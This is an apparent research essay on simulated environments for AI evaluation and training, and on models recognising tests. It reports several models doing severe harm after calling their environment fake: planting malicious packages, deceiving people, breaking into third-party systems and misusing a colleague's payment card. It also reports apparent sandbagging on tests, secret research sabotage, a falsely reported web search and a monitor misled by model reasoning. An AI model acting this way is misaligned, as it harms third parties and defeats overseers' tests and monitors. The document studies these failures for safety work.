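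Ordinary code can be more consistent, because a program stores its state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares code-based copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The researchers first restored the conditions under which the real tool had run, so that a missing user account wouldn't count as a fault in the copy. The copies scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of text similarity. The baseline tended to return generic errors where the real server gives specific codes.

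Simulated users are harder to check because a real person could say many different things. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses a language model to score them on seven qualities. The most heavily weighted quality, at 20%, is whether the user's messages respond to what the assistant said. Realistic behaviour and language count for 15%.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI starts its simulations from real work, so it has less to invent. Williams and colleagues developed the method mainly on ChatGPT conversations. They take a conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast against real traffic. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on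 a logarithmic scale).

Coding work is much harder to continue because the next step may depend on files and services outside the conversation. The team therefore gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
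- read-only access to network services.

One test of the simulator used about 120,000 coding runs from inside OpenAI. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a run's real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of its four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to the 54,218 internal coding tasks described earlier. Each included at least one tool call and had files that OpenAI could restore, so the simulator could run code in the restored workspace. Astra worked in the same software that employees use. Its new final turn was everything it did after the user's last message, which could include several tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol judged this comparison, in which the simulated run won 42.6% of the time.

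The judge was therefore right 57.4% of the time, only a little better than guessing. Some of its clues may have come from Astra's own style, since other models had produced the original runs. But it saw only one new turn. If every further turn gave it independent evidence of the same strength, its accuracy after n turns would be

Φ(0.187 √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.187 is the value that gives 57.4% for one turn. Accuracy would reach 72% after 10 turns and 97% after 100. In practice the same clues probably recur, so accuracy would rise more slowly. The judge also has an advantage that the agent lacks, because it sees the real run alongside the simulated one. Even so, a simulation that is hard to detect for one turn could become obvious over a long episode.

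A simulation can also give inaccurate results without the model detecting it. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while falsely reporting a web search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups. The team suspects that a mismatch in how it sampled replies was largely responsible, and has since fixed the mismatch.

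### How often models suspect a test

The most common measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The table gives rates from OpenAI's work and from Apollo Research's tests of Astra. The monitors differed, so comparisons within each group are more reliable than comparisons between groups.

| Setting | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
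| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | 0.018% |
| Simulated replies in ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.2 | 0.007% |
| Traditional tests for scheming | GPT-5.2 | 26.8% |
| Real coding tasks inside OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated final turns of coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated final turns of coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
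| Apollo Research's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Using real conversations makes simulations much more realistic. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

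Astra's 9.6% is harder to interpret. Sol voiced suspicion less than a third as often on the same tasks, so the rate depends on the model as well as the simulator. The 0.76% is an imperfect baseline because the original runs came from several models. OpenAI therefore considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. A better check would be to measure how often Astra suspects a test during real coding work.

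Apollo found high rates of evaluation awareness and had little time for testing, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra but scores similarly on most alignment tests. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. This criticism is reasonable, since the same score is weaker evidence about a model's behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises tests more often. thezvi also guesses from uneven scores that the model underperformed on some biology tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

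### Harm that models excuse as simulated

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic re-created its incidents by having an automated auditor run a simulated internet around a cybersecurity task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. In a set of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 behaved this way 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%.

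In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people it met as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after calling the environment a simulation.

The rate of severe harm in these runs is therefore the product of two others:

P(harm) = P(treats something as fake) × P(harm, given that it does)

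Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved, deciding less often that the environment was fake and, when they did, taking severe action less often.

The first factor isn't zero in the real world, so we can't conclude that these models are harmless there. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation during its incident. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual tool results from that run without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. This suggests that the context biased the model's reading of the evidence. More realistic details also wouldn't help with some kinds of reasoning. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a model argued that website certificates dated 2026 were a sign of fakery because it believed the year was 2025.

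The 82% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Messages from the auditor's simulated people can also read as though a language model wrote them. When they do, the model is right to be suspicious, and its only fault is the harm it does afterwards.

The excuse that an environment is simulated can mislead graders too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. A grader that reads the model's reasoning therefore needs instructions not to accept this excuse. The excuse would be more persuasive in a training simulation because it would be true.

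### What simulated training could teach

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, training could correct it only in episodes where it doesn't suspect one. In the other episodes, it earns the same reward as a model that always behaves well. If training episodes raised as much suspicion as Apollo's tests did at maximum effort, at most about half of them could correct the model. The share might be lower, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

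Some of Astra's results fit this worry. Its failures fell to zero on the planted cybersecurity targets and on a simulated message board that encouraged agents to misbehave, where Sol had followed the instructions in 52% of runs. In the more realistic coding simulation, serious misbehaviour fell only by about half.

Another explanation is that clear violations are easier to train away than ambiguous ones. In one of the coding failures, Astra was asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests and gave it far broader permissions than it needed. A model could do that carelessly and still recognise that attacking a server is forbidden. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so these results can't show which is correct.

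Capability training could teach a model that harm doesn't count in a simulation. In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's payment card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox. A grader that checks only whether the model bought the ticket would reward this.

Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may bias its models towards assuming they are in one. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation should still be about 91% sure after seeing evidence that is ten times more likely in the real world. Something like this may have affected Anthropic's internal research model, which spent a long time testing the real internet during its incident and decided that the internet was a complete replica.

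Better simulations could make this problem worse, because a model trained in thousands of realistic simulations learns that a world can seem real and still be fake. Teaching the model to avoid harm whenever the world might be real is more dependable. Developers can do this in fairly crude environments by penalising harmful actions even when the model correctly says that nothing is real. But cybersecurity training has to reward attacks on permitted simulated targets, so the rule must depend on whether the action is authorised rather than on how real the environment seems.

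### Ways to make a simulation more convincing

Starting from a real history is probably the most practical way to improve long episodes. In the database example, an episode could begin with 560,000 tokens of real work and simulate only the next few steps, so the model would see few simulated results that might reveal it is being tested.

The method works less well as the new run gets longer. The original run is one of the simulator's best sources of information, but Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. Recorded work also contains few disasters, so a simulation based on it will usually miss the rarest failures.

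Developers can also filter the simulator's output. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model score each tool result from 0 (certainly simulated) to 1 (certainly real). A developer could have the simulator write several versions of each result and keep the most convincing one, though this would take more computing on every step.

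High-fidelity environments avoid much of the problem by using working software. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) describes Surge AI's simulation of a company that sells computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, which the agent works with through 23 tools. Each rollout runs in its own container, which saves every change. The simulation includes flaws found in real companies, such as conflicting timestamps and searches that cut off their results without warning.

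The researchers trained the 357-billion-parameter model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of these customer support tasks. Its pass rate on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks of tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points. The experiment didn't compare the simulated company with a cruder version, so it can't show how much of the gain came from realism. It also measured capability, not safety, and the reward depended only on the agent's final response.

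An environment like this would still be useful for safety training. Mehta and colleagues report that models in it issue incorrect refunds or expose customers' personal information, so safety failures can arise without a planted trap. A developer would need to add a grader that checks the database and tool calls, which is much easier when the records are real data in a working program.

The remaining approach is to check whether a result holds in runs where the model doesn't mention being tested. OpenAI did this for its coding simulation. After it excluded tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

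Lynch and colleagues made a similar comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro in their research-sabotage scenario. The model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The rates are close, but there were too few runs to rule out a large difference. The team also chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't voice suspicion.

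These checks would miss a model that adjusts its behaviour when it recognises a test but has learned not to mention tests. This is a particular concern with Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol can.

### Realism over a long episode

None of these studies measures how realism changes with episode length. OpenAI's judge compared single final turns. Williams and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the accuracy of their forecasts, but this doesn't show whether longer simulations are easier to detect.

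The closest evidence comes from *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests how faithfully language models can simulate an environment, using 400 samples from 167 environments. It varies how complex a change a single action causes, but not how many steps come before that action. It also cites earlier work in which language models became less accurate at predicting the results of running a program as the number of interdependent updates grew. A simulator would have to track many such updates in a long episode.

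Coding tasks would allow a direct test of whether simulations become easier to detect as episodes get longer, because an agent can safely work in a real container. A developer could run the same tasks in a container and in a language-model simulation, then cut both records at 10, 100 and 300 steps. A judge would try to tell the real records from the simulated ones at each length, and a monitor would record when the agent first suspected that its environment was simulated. If detection became much easier with length, developers would have good reason to build long safety episodes from working software and use language-model simulators only to add the last few steps to a real history.
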